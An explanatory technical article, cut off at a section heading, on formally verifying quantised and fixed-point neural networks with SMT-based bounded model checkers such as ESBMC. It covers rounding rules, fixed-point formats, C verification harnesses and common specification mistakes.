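# Verifying quantised and fixed-point neural networks with SMT-based software model checking

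## Neural networks as programs, rounded arithmetic and model checking

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that tries to prove properties of trained neural networks, typically that a network gives an acceptable output for every input in some range, not only for the inputs tested. Most tools in the field treat the network as a mathematical function on the real numbers. But a device runs the network as a program, which stores numbers in a limited number of bits and rounds the results of many steps. Software model checking starts from that program. A tool translates the network's C code, including the rounding, into one large logical formula, and a solver either shows that no permitted input breaks the requirement or returns an input that does.

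In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) report that type conversion errors in ordinary software led to the loss in flight of a rocket worth 370 million dollars and to the deaths of military personnel after an air-defence missile malfunctioned. Whether rounding inside a neural network can do comparable harm depends on the network and on what its users require of it.

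### Neurons, layers and activation functions

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs x₁, …, xₘ by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias b), and passes the sum u through an activation function N:

```
u = w1*x1 + w2*x2 + ... + wm*xm + b
y = N(u)
```

Three activation functions matter here:

```
ReLU(u)    = max(0, u)
sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(-u))
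tanh(u)    = 2 * sigmoid(2u) - 1
```

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In C it is a single if-then-else. The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, maps it into the range from −1 to 1. Both need the exponential function, which is much harder for a solver to handle than an if-then-else.

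Neurons are grouped into layers. In a feed-forward network, each layer takes its inputs from the layer before, so values pass from input to output exactly once. A classifier has one output score per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. Training sets the weights and biases, which verification then treats as constants.

### Rounded numbers

Machine learning libraries usually represent numbers in the 32-bit floating-point format of the IEEE 754 standard. The format works like scientific notation in base two, with a sign, an exponent and a 23-bit fraction, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Arithmetic operations generally round their results to a representable number. As a result, (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c), and two programs that add up the same neuron's weighted inputs in different orders can produce results that differ in the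 last digits.

Rounding can also break properties that look too obvious to check. SoftSign, the function x / (|x| + 1), is a substitute for the sigmoid that takes less computation, and in exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows. Manino and colleagues give a pair of 32-bit inputs for which the computed value does decrease. The program returns 0.9375 at 15, but about 0.93749994 at roughly 15.00000286, three representable numbers higher. Even with a drop this small, a proof that relies on SoftSign never decreasing does not apply to the function the device computes.

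Fixed-point numbers are simpler. A format (k, l) has k bits for the sign and the integer part and l bits for the fraction, so its word length is k + l. Its values are the multiples of 1/2^l that fit in those bits. In the format (5, 3), for example, 3.25 is three units and two eighths, written as 00011 followed by 010. The values are evenly spaced and the arithmetic is integer arithmetic, which suits cheap, low-power hardware. However, the range is narrow, and a result outside it overflows.

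Fixed-point programs usually round when they multiply. The product of two numbers with l fractional bits has 2l fractional bits, so the program must remove l of them. Truncation drops the extra bits, which always rounds down in the usual two's complement representation. Rounding to nearest picks the closest representable value instead. Both methods are valid, but they produce networks that compute different functions.

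Quantisation converts the numbers in a trained network to a format with fewer bits. Nagel, Amjad and van Baalen (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, distinguish two methods. Post-training quantisation needs no retraining or labelled data, and in most cases it reaches 8 bits with accuracy close to the floating-point original. Quantisation-aware training needs both, but allows even fewer bits. The work on software model checking has mostly used post-training quantisation. However, accuracy is an average over test data, so accuracy close to the original does not show that a safety property holds for every input in a region.

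### Stating what must hold

A safety property of a network f has the form "x in H implies f(x) in G", where H is a region of inputs and G a region of outputs. For a controller, G might be the range of commands a motor can tolerate.

The main case is robustness. Take an input c, say an image of the letter A, and let H contain every input close to it. "Close" usually refers to the maximum norm, which measures the distance between two inputs by the largest change in any single coordinate:

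```
H = all x with |x_i - c_i| <= ε for every i
```

For an image, this means each pixel may become lighter or darker by up to ε, independently of the others. G is then the set of outputs in which A still has the highest score. An x in H whose output lies outside G is a counterexample, which machine learning researchers call an adversarial example in this setting.

The maximum norm is popular partly because it makes H a box, which a few linear inequalities can describe, whereas Euclidean distance would add squared terms to the formula. Robustness requires only that the network's answer stay constant across the box, so a network that misclassifies c can still be proved robust if it gives the same wrong answer for every other input in the box.

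### A verdict that depends on the rounding rule

A network with two neurons is enough to show why the arithmetic belongs in the proof. The example comes from Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, the study that supplies much of the evidence on this method:

```
f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2*x1 - 3*x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4*x2)
```

The requirement is f ≥ 2.7, and the input is (0.749, 0.498). In exact arithmetic the first neuron gives 0.004 and the second 2.741, so f is 2.745 and the requirement holds.

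In the format (4, 6), the network's values are multiples of 1/64. The first input is 47.936 sixty-fourths and the second is 31.872. Neither is a whole number, so both must be rounded. The weights are integers, so no rounding occurs after that, and the result depends on how the program converts the two inputs.

| Arithmetic | x₁ | x₂ | First neuron | Second neuron | f | f ≥ 2.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
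| Exact | 0.749 | 0.498 | 0.004 | 2.741 | 2.745 | yes |
| 6 fractional bits, truncation | 47/64 | 31/64 | 1/64 | 171/64 | 2.6875 | no |
| 6 fractional bits, nearest | 48/64 | 32/64 | 0 | 176/64 | 2.75 | yes |

Sena and colleagues report a quantised output of 2.6867. This cannot be exact, because it is not a multiple of 1/64, but it is close to the truncated value and leads to the same verdict. The last two rows use the same network, input and number of bits, so the change in rounding rule alone flips the verdict. A verifier that uses exact real arithmetic would report this input as safe, which is correct for the mathematical formula but not for a device that truncates.

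In the same example, truncating the threshold can also hide the failure. If the programmer stores 2.7 in the same format with truncation, it becomes 172/64, or 2.6875. The failing output then equals the threshold, so the check passes. Sena and colleagues warn in a footnote that the constants in a property must be handled carefully.

### Satisfiability, theories and machine words

Satisfiability solvers can settle such questions. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and decides whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. The formula "(p or q) and not p" is satisfiable because it is true when p is false and q is true. Adding "and not q" makes it unsatisfiable.

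Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, extends this to formulas about numbers, arrays and other objects that a theory describes. The formula "x > 3 and y > x and y < 4" has a solution in the real numbers but none in the integers, so the result can depend on the theory. SMT solvers combine a SAT core, which handles the logical structure, with a separate procedure for each theory, as Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) explain in *ESBMC*, a survey of the tool of that name.

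The relevant SMT theory for quantised networks is that of fixed-size bit-vectors, which models machine words. SMT-LIB's *new bitvector theories/logics*, which lists operations in the common input language of SMT solvers, defines addition and multiplication on m-bit words modulo 2^m. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 127 + 1 therefore equals −128 in the formula, as it does on a typical processor. Other operations join two words or extract a range of bits from one. The official definition, *FixedSizeBitVectors* (Barrett, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010), is still being revised, and operators that detect overflow were added in 2023.

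These few operations are enough for fixed-point arithmetic. To multiply two numbers in the format (4, 6), the formula widens both 10-bit words to 20 bits, multiplies them, and extracts the ten bits that belong to the format. The six surplus fractional bits are dropped, as they are on the device. An encoding is bit-precise if it reproduces every rounding and overflow in this way.

SMT has a dedicated theory for floating-point numbers. The alternative is to encode each operation in Boolean variables, but Dantas and colleagues note that a single 64-bit addition then takes thousands of clauses.

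### How a bounded model checker works

A bounded model checker builds such formulas from source code. Bounded model checking dates from 1999, and the best-known tool for C is CBMC. *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) describes it in detail. "Assume" statements added to the code restrict which executions the checker considers, and added "assert" statements specify what must hold in them.

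The two-neuron network serves again as an example. Let every variable count sixty-fourths, so that the program contains only integers. The threshold 2.7 is 172.8 sixty-fourths, which means that f must be at least 173. And let the property cover a small region this time, all inputs within 1/64 of (0.75, 0.5) in the maximum norm:

```c
assume(x1 >= 47 && x1 <= 49);
assume(x2 >= 31 && x2 <= 33);
a = 2*x1 - 3*x2;
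if (a < 0) a = 0;
b = x1 + 4*x2;
if (b < 0) b = 0;
f = a + b;
assert(f >= 173);
```

The checker first unrolls all loops, that is, it replaces each loop with as many copies of its body as the bound allows. This program has none. Next it removes the notion of time. The variable a first holds the weighted sum and later the output of the ReLU, but a variable in a formula has one value. So the checker gives each assignment its own variable, a form known as static single assignment, and turns each "if" into a choice between two values. Finally it adds the negation of the assertion:

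```
47 <= x1 <= 49  and  31 <= x2 <= 33
a1 = 2*x1 - 3*x2
a2 = (if a1 < 0 then 0 else a1)
b1 = x1 + 4*x2
b2 = (if b1 < 0 then 0 else b1)
f1 = a2 + b2
f1 < 173
```

The solver searches for values that make all seven lines true. Because of the last line, any solution is an execution that breaks the property. Only one of the nine possible inputs gives a solution. It is the truncated input from the table, x1 = 47 and x2 = 31, with a1 = 1, b1 = 171 and f1 = 172. The solver returns all of these values, so the user receives the offending input and every intermediate result leading to the bad output.

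If the requirement were 2.68 instead, or 171.52 sixty-fourths, the last line would become f1 < 172 and no input in the region would satisfy the formula. An "unsatisfiable" result would then prove that the property holds for all nine inputs.

With only nine inputs, a loop that tried them all would work as well as a solver. An image with 25 pixels and three permitted values per pixel has about 847 billion possible inputs. A solver avoids trying each one because, when a partial choice of values leads to a contradiction, it records the cause and rules out every other choice that shares it.

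Bit-precise formulas also expose errors that are easy to overlook in the source. Kroening and colleagues run CBMC on a short function that computes the absolute value of a 32-bit integer. With arithmetic overflow checking on, CBMC produces a formula with 221 variables and 203 clauses. A SAT solver takes about four milliseconds to find the failing input, −2,147,483,648, which is the only 32-bit integer whose negation does not fit into 32 bits.

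ESBMC, the checker used in most of the work on quantised networks, started from CBMC's front end and translates programs into SMT formulas. According to *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software* (2009), the reason for using SMT is that formulas with only true-or-false variables lose the program's high-level structure and become large when the program contains complex expressions or large arrays. By version 7.7, from 2025, ESBMC could pass the same formula to any of six solvers.

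### When the bound stops mattering

For many programs, bounded model checking gives a weaker guarantee than unbounded verification, because a clean result at one bound does not rule out errors in longer executions. Kroening and colleagues show a program that acquires and releases a lock inside a loop with no useful upper limit. CBMC finds no error with one iteration of the loop, but finds a violated assertion with two.

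The unrolled program covers every execution of the original if no execution exceeds the bound. CBMC can check this by placing an unwinding assertion, which states that the loop has ended, after the last copy of the loop body. In a binary search over an array of 16 elements, this assertion holds at a bound of six and fails at any smaller bound.

Feed-forward networks meet this condition almost by definition. Their code contains loops, for instance over the 25 inputs of a neuron, but the size of the layer fixes the number of passes, whatever the input. After full unrolling, the program is a long, finite list of multiplications, additions and case distinctions, and an unsatisfiable formula proves the property for every input in H. A recurrent network feeds its own results back in, so the same argument holds only for input sequences of limited length. Programs with unlimited loops need additional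 techniques such as k-induction, where the verifier tries to show that a property that has held for k consecutive steps must also hold for the next one.

A verification method is sound if it never classifies an unsafe network as safe. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always determines whether a network is safe, without false alarms. Bounded model checking of a fully unrolled network is in principle both sound and complete, provided that the formula reproduces the device's arithmetic and the tools contain no errors. It can require a lot of time and memory, and the requirement grows with the number of neurons.

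### The 2021 study and its test suite

Sena and colleagues (2021) applied this scheme to fixed-point networks with ESBMC and added several steps to make the formulas easier to solve. A forerunner, *Incremental Bounded Model Checking of Artificial Neural Networks in CUDA* (Sena, Bessa and colleagues, 2019), checked networks written for Nvidia graphics processors and produced 28 adversarial examples. Song, Manino and colleagues (2021) later released the method as *QNNVerifier*, an open-source tool that accepts networks in several common file formats.

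Most of the study's experiments use two small networks. One classifies irises by the length and width of their sepals and petals, using a classic data set of 150 flowers from three species. It has four inputs, a layer of seven neurons and three outputs, with tanh activation. The other recognises vowels in grey-scale images of 5 × 5 pixels. It has 25 inputs, one per pixel, followed by layers of 10, 4 and 5 neurons, with sigmoid activation. The iris network has 59 parameters (connection weights and biases), and the vowel network has 329.

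All properties in the two suites are robustness properties over boxes. Each iris species has nine boxes around a typical flower, with sizes from 1 to 50 per cent of each measurement's range, which makes 27 properties. Each of the five vowels has five boxes around the clean image, with side lengths from 10 to 120, which makes 25. The standard experiments run every property at word lengths of 8, 16 and 32 bits, giving 81 runs for the irises and 75 for the vowels.

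The 156 runs cover a narrow range of cases. They consist of 52 questions about two networks, each checked at three word lengths, and the boxes around any one centre are nested. The authors suspect that networks trained on such small data sets are not very robust, which would make counterexamples easier to find than in other networks. A third suite, with larger ReLU networks for aircraft collision avoidance, is used for comparison with other verifiers.

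The experiments used ESBMC 6.6.0 on a machine with 128 GB of memory, generally without a limit on time or memory. Runs recorded as a "timeout" needed too much memory.

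## Writing the network and its safety property as a C program

Training leaves a network in a file that machine learning libraries can read and software model checkers cannot. A checker needs a C program that performs the same calculation in the device's arithmetic, together with the safety property. QNNVerifier gets there in five steps, as Song and colleagues describe:

1. The tool converts the trained model to C.
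2. The user adds assume and assert statements that express the property.
3. The static analyser Frama-C computes an interval for each neuron, and the tool writes these intervals into the code as further assume statements.
4. The tool replaces arithmetic operations with fixed-point versions and activation functions with lookup tables.
5. ESBMC checks the resulting file.

If ESBMC returns a counterexample, the user has to retrain the network or change its number format, and then start again.

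### From a trained model to C

QNNVerifier reads models from the machine learning libraries Keras and TensorFlow, as well as files in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) and NNet, a simple format that can only describe fully connected feed-forward networks. ONNX records a network's layers and parameters but does not specify the order in which a program adds up a neuron's weighted inputs. One library may add them from left to right and another in pairs, which can give different results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 16,777,216, because rounding removes each 1 in turn, while adding the two ones first gives 16,777,218.

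Converters such as onnx2c and keras2c fix one order of operations in the C code they generate. Manino and colleagues chose them for their benchmark because both target microcontrollers and produce plain C. The verification verdict applies to the generated C file. It carries over to a device that runs the same code, but not automatically to one that runs the same ONNX file through another library.

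Manino and colleagues came across the difference when they translated properties from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, into C. Real-valued verifiers had reported 208 of these properties as unsafe and supplied counterexamples. When the team ran the counterexamples through the generated C code, they could not reproduce a violation for two of the properties, only about 1 per cent, although one had five counterexamples and the other six. Replaying counterexamples only tests the "unsafe" verdicts, so the team had to trust the real-valued tools for the "safe" ones.

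For a small network, a programmer can also write the C code by hand. A 2023 University of Manchester dissertation, which shares its title with the study by Sena and colleagues, uses both handwritten code and code generated by keras2c. The generated code stores each set of values in a structure containing a pointer to an array, the number of dimensions, the number of elements and the shape. The dissertation describes handwritten code as preferable for small networks because generated code contains more redundancy. A programmer writing code by hand may copy a weight incorrectly, but running the original model and the C program on the same test inputs and comparing the outputs catches most such errors.

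Classifiers often end in a softmax layer, which turns the scores into probabilities. The C program can usually omit this layer because softmax preserves the order of the scores, so Sena and colleagues compare the scores directly. This is exact for real numbers, but a device that computes softmax in rounded arithmetic and then picks the largest probability could give two different scores the same probability.

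### Fixed-point operations as C functions

Standard C has no fixed-point type. The program therefore stores each value as an integer that counts multiples of 1/2^l, and it calls a function wherever the original code adds or multiplies. A minimal version for the format (4, 6), with truncation and a ReLU neuron, looks like this:

```c
#include <assert.h>
#include <stdint.h>

#define K 4                        /* sign and integer bits */
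#define L 6                        /* fractional bits */
typedef int32_t fxp_t;             /* counts sixty-fourths */

fxp_t wrap(int32_t v) {            /* keep the lowest K+L bits */
    int32_t m = 1 << (K + L);
    v = v & (m - 1);
    return v >= m / 2 ? v - m : v;
}

fxp_t fxp_add(fxp_t a, fxp_t b)  { return wrap(a + b); }
fxp_t fxp_mult(fxp_t a, fxp_t b) { return wrap((a * b) >> L); }

fxp_t neuron(const fxp_t *w, const fxp_t *x, int m, fxp_t b) {
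    fxp_t sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < m; i++)
        sum = fxp_add(sum, fxp_mult(w[i], x[i]));
    sum = fxp_add(sum, b);
    return sum < 0 ? 0 : sum;      /* ReLU */
}
```

The program calculates in 32-bit integers, which are wider than the calculation needs, and `wrap` then reduces the result to the format's ten bits. The right shift in `fxp_mult` drops the product's six surplus fractional bits. Longer word lengths need 64-bit integers for the intermediate product.

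Sena and colleagues divide the work in the same way. Their functions come from earlier work on digital controllers, where they report that the functions have been extensively validated. In their version of the neuron, the weights, inputs and bias are C floats, and a further function, `fxp_float_to_fxp`, converts each of them to fixed point before use. The program sets the number of integer and fractional bits once, in a preprocessor directive, and every operation in the network uses that setting.

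Such functions contain rounding rules that are easy to overlook. The dissertation converts a float by multiplying it by 2^l and casting the product to an integer. A C cast rounds towards zero, whereas the right shift in `fxp_mult` rounds down on ordinary processors, so the two agree for positive numbers but can differ for negative ones. With l = 6, for example, a weight of −0.3 scales to −19.2, which the cast turns into −19 and a shift would turn into −20. The C standard also lets the compiler decide how to right-shift a negative number. A bit-precise model has to copy what the device does at each of these places, because the word "truncation" does not specify how to round negative numbers.

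### Choosing the integer and fractional bits

A format (k, l) represents values from −2^(k−1) to 2^(k−1) − 2^(−l) in steps of 2^(−l). The maximum is one step below 2^(k−1) because zero uses one of the non-negative bit patterns.

| Format | Smallest value | Largest value | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | −2 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| (5, 2) | −16 | 15.75 | 0.25 |
| (6, 2) | −32 | 31.75 | 0.25 |
| (7, 1) | −64 | 63.5 | 0.5 |
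| (4, 6) | −8 | 7.984375 | 0.015625 |

Sena and colleagues give 3.75 as the largest value in the format (2, 2). This is a slip, because their definition of k includes the sign bit, so the largest value is 1.75. Their advice in the same passage is still right, because a variable that ranges from −15.5 to 15.5 overflows (2, 2) but fits in (5, 2).

To choose k, the designer needs the largest value that any neuron can produce. Sena and colleagues first scale all inputs to the range from 0 to 1. The size of a neuron's weighted sum then has a simple upper limit:

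```
|w1*x1 + ... + wm*xm + b|  <=  |w1| + ... + |wm| + |b|
```

The same limit holds in later layers of the iris and vowel networks, because tanh and sigmoid outputs never exceed 1 in absolute value. It also holds for every partial sum. Interval analysis with Frama-C can compute the ranges instead.

The iris network's largest value is 23.3. Five integer bits, including the sign, cover magnitudes only up to 16, and six cover up to 32, so k must be at least 6. The vowel network's largest value is 53.9, which is between 32 and 64, so k must be at least 7.

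ReLU networks are harder to fit because a ReLU passes large values on, so the bounds can grow from layer to layer. For the aircraft collision avoidance networks, Sena and colleagues needed 28 integer bits in a 32-bit word, which leaves four fractional bits and a step of 1/16. A conversion that rounds towards zero would set every weight smaller than 1/16 in magnitude to zero, so even at 32 bits the network being verified may differ considerably from the trained one.

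The shortage of fractional bits is worse with short words. If the integer part keeps its minimum size, an 8-bit iris network uses the format (6, 2) and an 8-bit vowel network uses (7, 1), where a sigmoid can only return 0, 0.5 or 1. The study is inconsistent here, because its discussion of 8-bit vowel images mentions (4, 4), whose largest value is just below 8 and which would overflow at 53.9. This matters for reproducing the 8-bit results, since (4, 4) and (7, 1) produce different networks with different failures.

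### Wrap-around and saturation

When a result leaves the range, the program can wrap around or saturate. Wrap-around keeps the lowest bits, so the value jumps to the other end of the range. In the format (5, 2), 20 becomes −12. If 20 was a classifier's highest score, it may now be the lowest. Saturation replaces the result with the nearest end of the range, here 15.75. This error is usually smaller, although scores of 17 and 20 would both become 15.75 and tie.

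Sena and colleagues model two's complement arithmetic with wrap-around. The Manchester dissertation instead passes results through a function called `check_overflow`, which saturates. Both are reasonable models, but of different devices, and they also differ in whether the order of addition matters. In the format (2, 2):

| Calculation | Exact | Wrap-around | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5 + 1.5) − 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
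| (1.5 − 1.5) + 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With wrap-around, the intermediate sum of 3 becomes −1, and subtracting 1.5 gives −2.5, which wraps back to 1.5. Wrap-around addition always gives the right total if that total fits, even when intermediate sums overflow. With saturation, the intermediate sum becomes 1.75, and the final total is 1.25 too low. A model of a saturating device must therefore add in the same order as the device, whereas the order doesn't matter for a wrapping device once the program has rounded the products.

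The checker does not report these overflows by itself. The sum in the code above always fits in a 32-bit C integer, so exceeding the ten-bit range does not cause an overflow in C. To rule out ten-bit overflows, a designer can add an assertion to `wrap` that v lies between −512 and 511, and run the checker on that property separately.

### A complete harness

A harness is the part of the program that supplies the inputs and specifies the property. The harness below completes the code for the format (4, 6). The network is a toy classifier that identifies which of two sensor readings is higher. It halves each reading and compares the results.

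```c
int nondet_int(void);

int main(void) {
    const fxp_t w0[2] = {32, 0};       /* 0.5 and 0 */
    const fxp_t w1[2] = {0, 32};       /* 0 and 0.5 */
    fxp_t x[2];
    x[0] = nondet_int();
    x[1] = nondet_int();

    __ESBMC_assume(x[0] >= 44 && x[0] <= 46);
    __ESBMC_assume(x[1] >= 47 && x[1] <= 49);

    fxp_t y0 = neuron(w0, x, 2, 0);
    fxp_t y1 = neuron(w1, x, 2, 0);

    int winner = (y1 > y0) ? 1 : 0;    /* a tie goes to class 0 */
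    assert(winner == 1);
    return 0;
}
```

Each input comes from `nondet_int`, a function with no body whose result ESBMC treats as an arbitrary integer. The assume statements restrict the inputs to the region H, a box of nine points in which the second reading is always higher than the first. The assert statement describes the region G, which contains all outputs for which the classifier picks class 1.

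In exact arithmetic the property holds, because halving two numbers preserves their order. The C program violates it for exactly one of the nine inputs. Half of 46 is 23, and half of 47 is 23.5, which truncates to 23. The scores tie, and class 0 wins. If `fxp_mult` rounded to the nearest value instead, 23.5 would become 24 and all nine inputs would pass.

This harness picks its inputs directly in the device's number format, which suits a sensor that delivers integers. Sena and colleagues instead use `nondet_float`, state the box in decimals, and have the program convert the inputs to the device's format, so the proof covers the conversion. Their version suits a device that receives floating-point readings and rounds them itself.

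Other tools have their own names for these functions. The software verification competition SV-COMP has standardised `__VERIFIER_nondet_float`, `__VERIFIER_assume` and an error function, `reach_error`, which a safe program never calls. A harness in this style runs on many verifiers without changes. In either style, an assume or assert statement can contain any condition that C can express, so the user can specify more than box-shaped input regions and properties about the winning class.

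### Mistakes in the harness

A mistake in the harness can make the checker report success without verifying the intended property. The most dangerous mistake is a set of assumptions that no input satisfies. For example, a programmer might swap two bounds and write `x[1] >= 49 && x[1] <= 47`. As Manino and colleagues explain, a failed assumption makes the rest of the path unreachable, and the path counts as correct. The checker then reports success for any assertion that follows. A suspiciously fast "safe" is a symptom of this mistake, and adding `assert(0)` after the assumptions tests for it. If the checker still reports success, it has found no execution that reaches that line.

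Assumptions can also be too strong without contradicting one another. This can happen in QNNVerifier because it computes the neuron intervals in step 3, before it introduces fixed-point arithmetic in step 4. For the two-neuron network from the first section at the input (0.749, 0.498), the second neuron's value is 2.741 in exact arithmetic, but a program that truncates to sixty-fourths computes 171/64, or about 2.672. An assume statement with the exact value as its lower bound would discard this execution, and the violation with it. The walk-through by Sena and colleagues avoids the problem by introducing fixed-point arithmetic before it computes the intervals.

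Floating-point inputs bring in two special kinds of value. An unconstrained float can be infinite, or it can be NaN ("not a number"), the result of operations such as zero divided by zero. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so the wording of a condition matters:

```c
__ESBMC_assume(x >= 0 && x <= 1);      /* excludes NaN */
__ESBMC_assume(!(x < 0 || x > 1));     /* lets NaN through */
```

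For ordinary numbers the two lines are equivalent. The second one produces a counterexample full of NaNs, which has nothing to do with the weights. The reverse case gives no warning. A harness that calls the error function if `y < limit` accepts a NaN output because the comparison is false, whereas `assert(y >= limit)` rejects it. One-sided bounds such as `x >= 0` exclude NaN but admit infinity, and infinity divided by infinity is NaN. Manino and colleagues therefore exclude both explicitly with `isnan` and `isinf` when they test whether SoftSign ever decreases.

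Constants are another source of error. A threshold can round to the failing value, as 2.7 did in the format (4, 6), and the bounds of the input region can round too. For example, a permitted change of ε = 0.01 per input is 0.64 in units of 1/64, which truncation turns into 0. The input region then shrinks to a single point, so the robustness proof covers only one input.

The 8-bit iris runs come close to this case. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the boxes have sides from 0.01 to 0.5. If the format was (6, 2), with steps of 0.25, each input can take at most two values after conversion in the smallest boxes and at most three in the largest. With four inputs, there are at most 81 combinations, few enough to try one by one. A "safe" verdict at 8 bits would still be correct for that device, but it would be much weaker evidence of robustness than the same verdict at 32 bits.

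Ties between classes become more frequent as the format gets coarser, and the assertion has to treat them as the device does. The Manchester dissertation finds the predicted class with a loop that starts at the first score and moves on only when it meets a strictly higher one, so the first of the tied classes wins. For a device that runs this loop, `assert(y1 > y0)` is correct when class 1 is required, but `assert(y0 > y1)` raises false alarms when class 0 is required, because class 0 also wins ties. Accepting a tie that the required class loses is worse, because it can hide a real error. In the toy classifier, `assert(y1 >= y0)` holds for all nine inputs, so the checker would report the program safe even though it misclassifies one of them. Copying the device's selection code into the harness and asserting which class it returns avoids both mistakes.

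Ordinary C errors in the harness matter too. A sample harness in Manino and colleagues' paper has a semicolon directly after the condition of its if statement, so the program as printed calls the error function for every permitted input, whatever the network outputs. It is good practice to test a new harness on one property that must hold and one that must fail.

### What the 2021 runs left out

Besides assertions, ESBMC checks by default for invalid pointers, reads and writes outside an array, and division by zero. Sena and colleagues switched these additional checks off for their experiments and set ESBMC to assume that memory allocation always succeeds. A "safe" result in their experiments therefore means that no permitted input violates the assertion, provided the program contains no memory errors.

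Turning off the array-bounds check is a defensible way to save time when a converter generated the code, with fixed loops and arrays of known size. Lookup tables need more care because the program computes the table index from a neuron's value, so an unexpectedly large value could cause a read outside the table. One separate run with the check on, for each network and input region, would show whether this can happen.

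The experiments also used the option `-fixedbv`, which changes the meaning of C's `float` and `double` types. ESBMC can treat them as either floating-point or fixed-point numbers, depending on the user's options, as Gadelha, Cordeiro and Nicole explain in *Encoding floating-point numbers using the SMT theory in ESBMC*. According to *Floating Point*, a chapter in CPROVER's manual for CBMC and related tools, CBMC's option of the same name gives the upper half of the bits to the integer part and the lower half to the fraction. ESBMC began as a fork of CBMC 2.9, so its option probably divides the bits in the same way. A 32-bit `float` would then have the format (16, 16), with a range of about ±32,768 and steps of 1/65,536.

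In a harness with `nondet_float`, the inputs would therefore already be fixed-point numbers before `fxp_float_to_fxp` converts them to the format under test. This makes little difference if the inputs are between 0 and 1 and the target format is coarser. But larger inputs can be too large for the initial format. In one example from Song and colleagues, an input ranges up to 60,760, which does not fit into (16, 16).

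For a device that computes in floating point, `-fixedbv` is the wrong model. Gadelha and colleagues give a program that copies an uninitialised float x into y and asserts that the two are equal. The assertion always holds with fixed-point numbers, but with floating-point numbers it fails when x is NaN, because NaN does not equal itself. The option for floating-point arithmetic is `--floatbv`, which ESBMC's *Usage* demonstrates on a program with an unknown `double`.

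Even then, the compiler can change the floating-point results. CPROVER evaluates each floating-point operation at the precision of its operands and rounds each result separately. Some compilers merge x·y + c into a single instruction that rounds only once. Others, on older 32-bit Intel processors, keep intermediate results in a more precise format. The GCC option `-ffast-math` allows further changes that break the IEEE 754 rules. CPROVER's recommended GCC settings omit `-ffast-math` and include `-ffp-contract=off`, among other flags. The accuracy of functions such as the exponential is a separate problem, because C compilers need not specify it.

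### Modelled arithmetic and deployed arithmetic

QNNVerifier supports any fixed-point format, but only one format for the whole network. Many quantised networks on real devices use a different scheme, which Nagel and colleagues describe in their white paper. Each set of values, such as the weights of one layer, has its own scale S and its own zero point Z, and a stored 8-bit integer q stands for the real number

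```
r = S * (q - Z)
```

A fixed-point format is the special case with Z = 0 and S = 1/2^l throughout. Choosing S freely makes a large difference at 8 bits. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1 while its sums reach 53.9. If both use the format (7, 1), every weight becomes zero. If the weights have their own scale, they can be spread over 255 levels less than 0.001 apart.

The arithmetic of a neuron follows from the formula. Weights usually have a zero point of 0, so let wᵢ = S_w·pᵢ and xᵢ = S_x·(qᵢ − Z_x), and store the bias as an integer B in units of S_w·S_x. Then:

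```
acc  =  p1*(q1 - Zx) + ... + pm*(qm - Zx) + B
real value of the sum  =  Sw * Sx * acc
output  =  clamp( Zy + round(M * acc), -128, 127 ),   M = Sw*Sx / Sy
```

The program computes the accumulator, `acc`, in 32-bit integers. If the weights lie between −127 and 127, no product exceeds 32,385 in magnitude, so the accumulator can hold the sum of about 66,000 products without overflowing. The calculation is exact until the program rescales the accumulator to 8 bits, when it rounds once per neuron. By contrast, `fxp_mult` rounds every product. For five products of 23.5 units each, it gives 5 × 23 = 115, while a wide accumulator gives 117.5 and loses at most one unit when it rounds.

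| | One global fixed-point format | 8-bit integers with scale and zero point |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | the same everywhere | separate for each set of values |
| Products | rounded one by one | exact, in a 32-bit accumulator |
| Rounding steps per neuron | one for each input | one rescaling at the end |
| Result out of range | wraps around | clamped to −128 or 127 |

Google's TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers and Arm's CMSIS-NN, two widely used libraries for small devices, both follow the integer scheme. The rescaling factor M is rarely a power of two, so the program approximates it with an integer multiplication and a shift. For M = 0.004, it can multiply by 1,099,511,628 and shift the result right by 38 places. Some versions of this step round twice, once after the multiplication and once after part of the shift, and CMSIS-NN has a build option to round only once. The two methods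 can give different results. For example, rounding 0.4375 to the nearest half and then to the nearest integer, with halves going up, gives 1, while rounding it directly to the nearest integer gives 0.

The 8-bit results from 2021 are therefore poor evidence about 8-bit networks in this scheme, which wastes far fewer bits and rounds less often. A verdict on the C program applies to such a network only if the program reproduces the network's scales and zero points, accumulator width, exact rescaling step, clamping and input conversion.

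A software model checker can express this scheme because it consists of integer multiplications, additions, shifts and comparisons. Formats can also vary within a program. In *Tight Error Analysis in Fixed-point Arithmetic*, Simić, Bemporad and colleagues rewrite fixed-point programs with a different precision for each variable as integer operations on bit-vectors, then check whether the numerical error can exceed a given size.

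The most direct way to close the gap is to give the checker the library's own C code, with the network's stored integers as constants. This works if the device runs that C code. Libraries such as CMSIS-NN also contain faster versions of the same functions that use special processor instructions. A C checker cannot analyse these versions without a C model of each instruction. Without such models, the user must either build the portable version for the device or show separately that the fast version returns the same integers.

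## Replacing sigmoid and tanh with lookup tables

The iris and vowel networks use tanh and sigmoid, so their C code needs an exponential function. QNNVerifier avoids calling it by storing precomputed values of the activation function in a table. The table makes the SMT formula much easier to solve, but the checker then analyses a slightly different network.

### Why an exponential costs more than a ReLU

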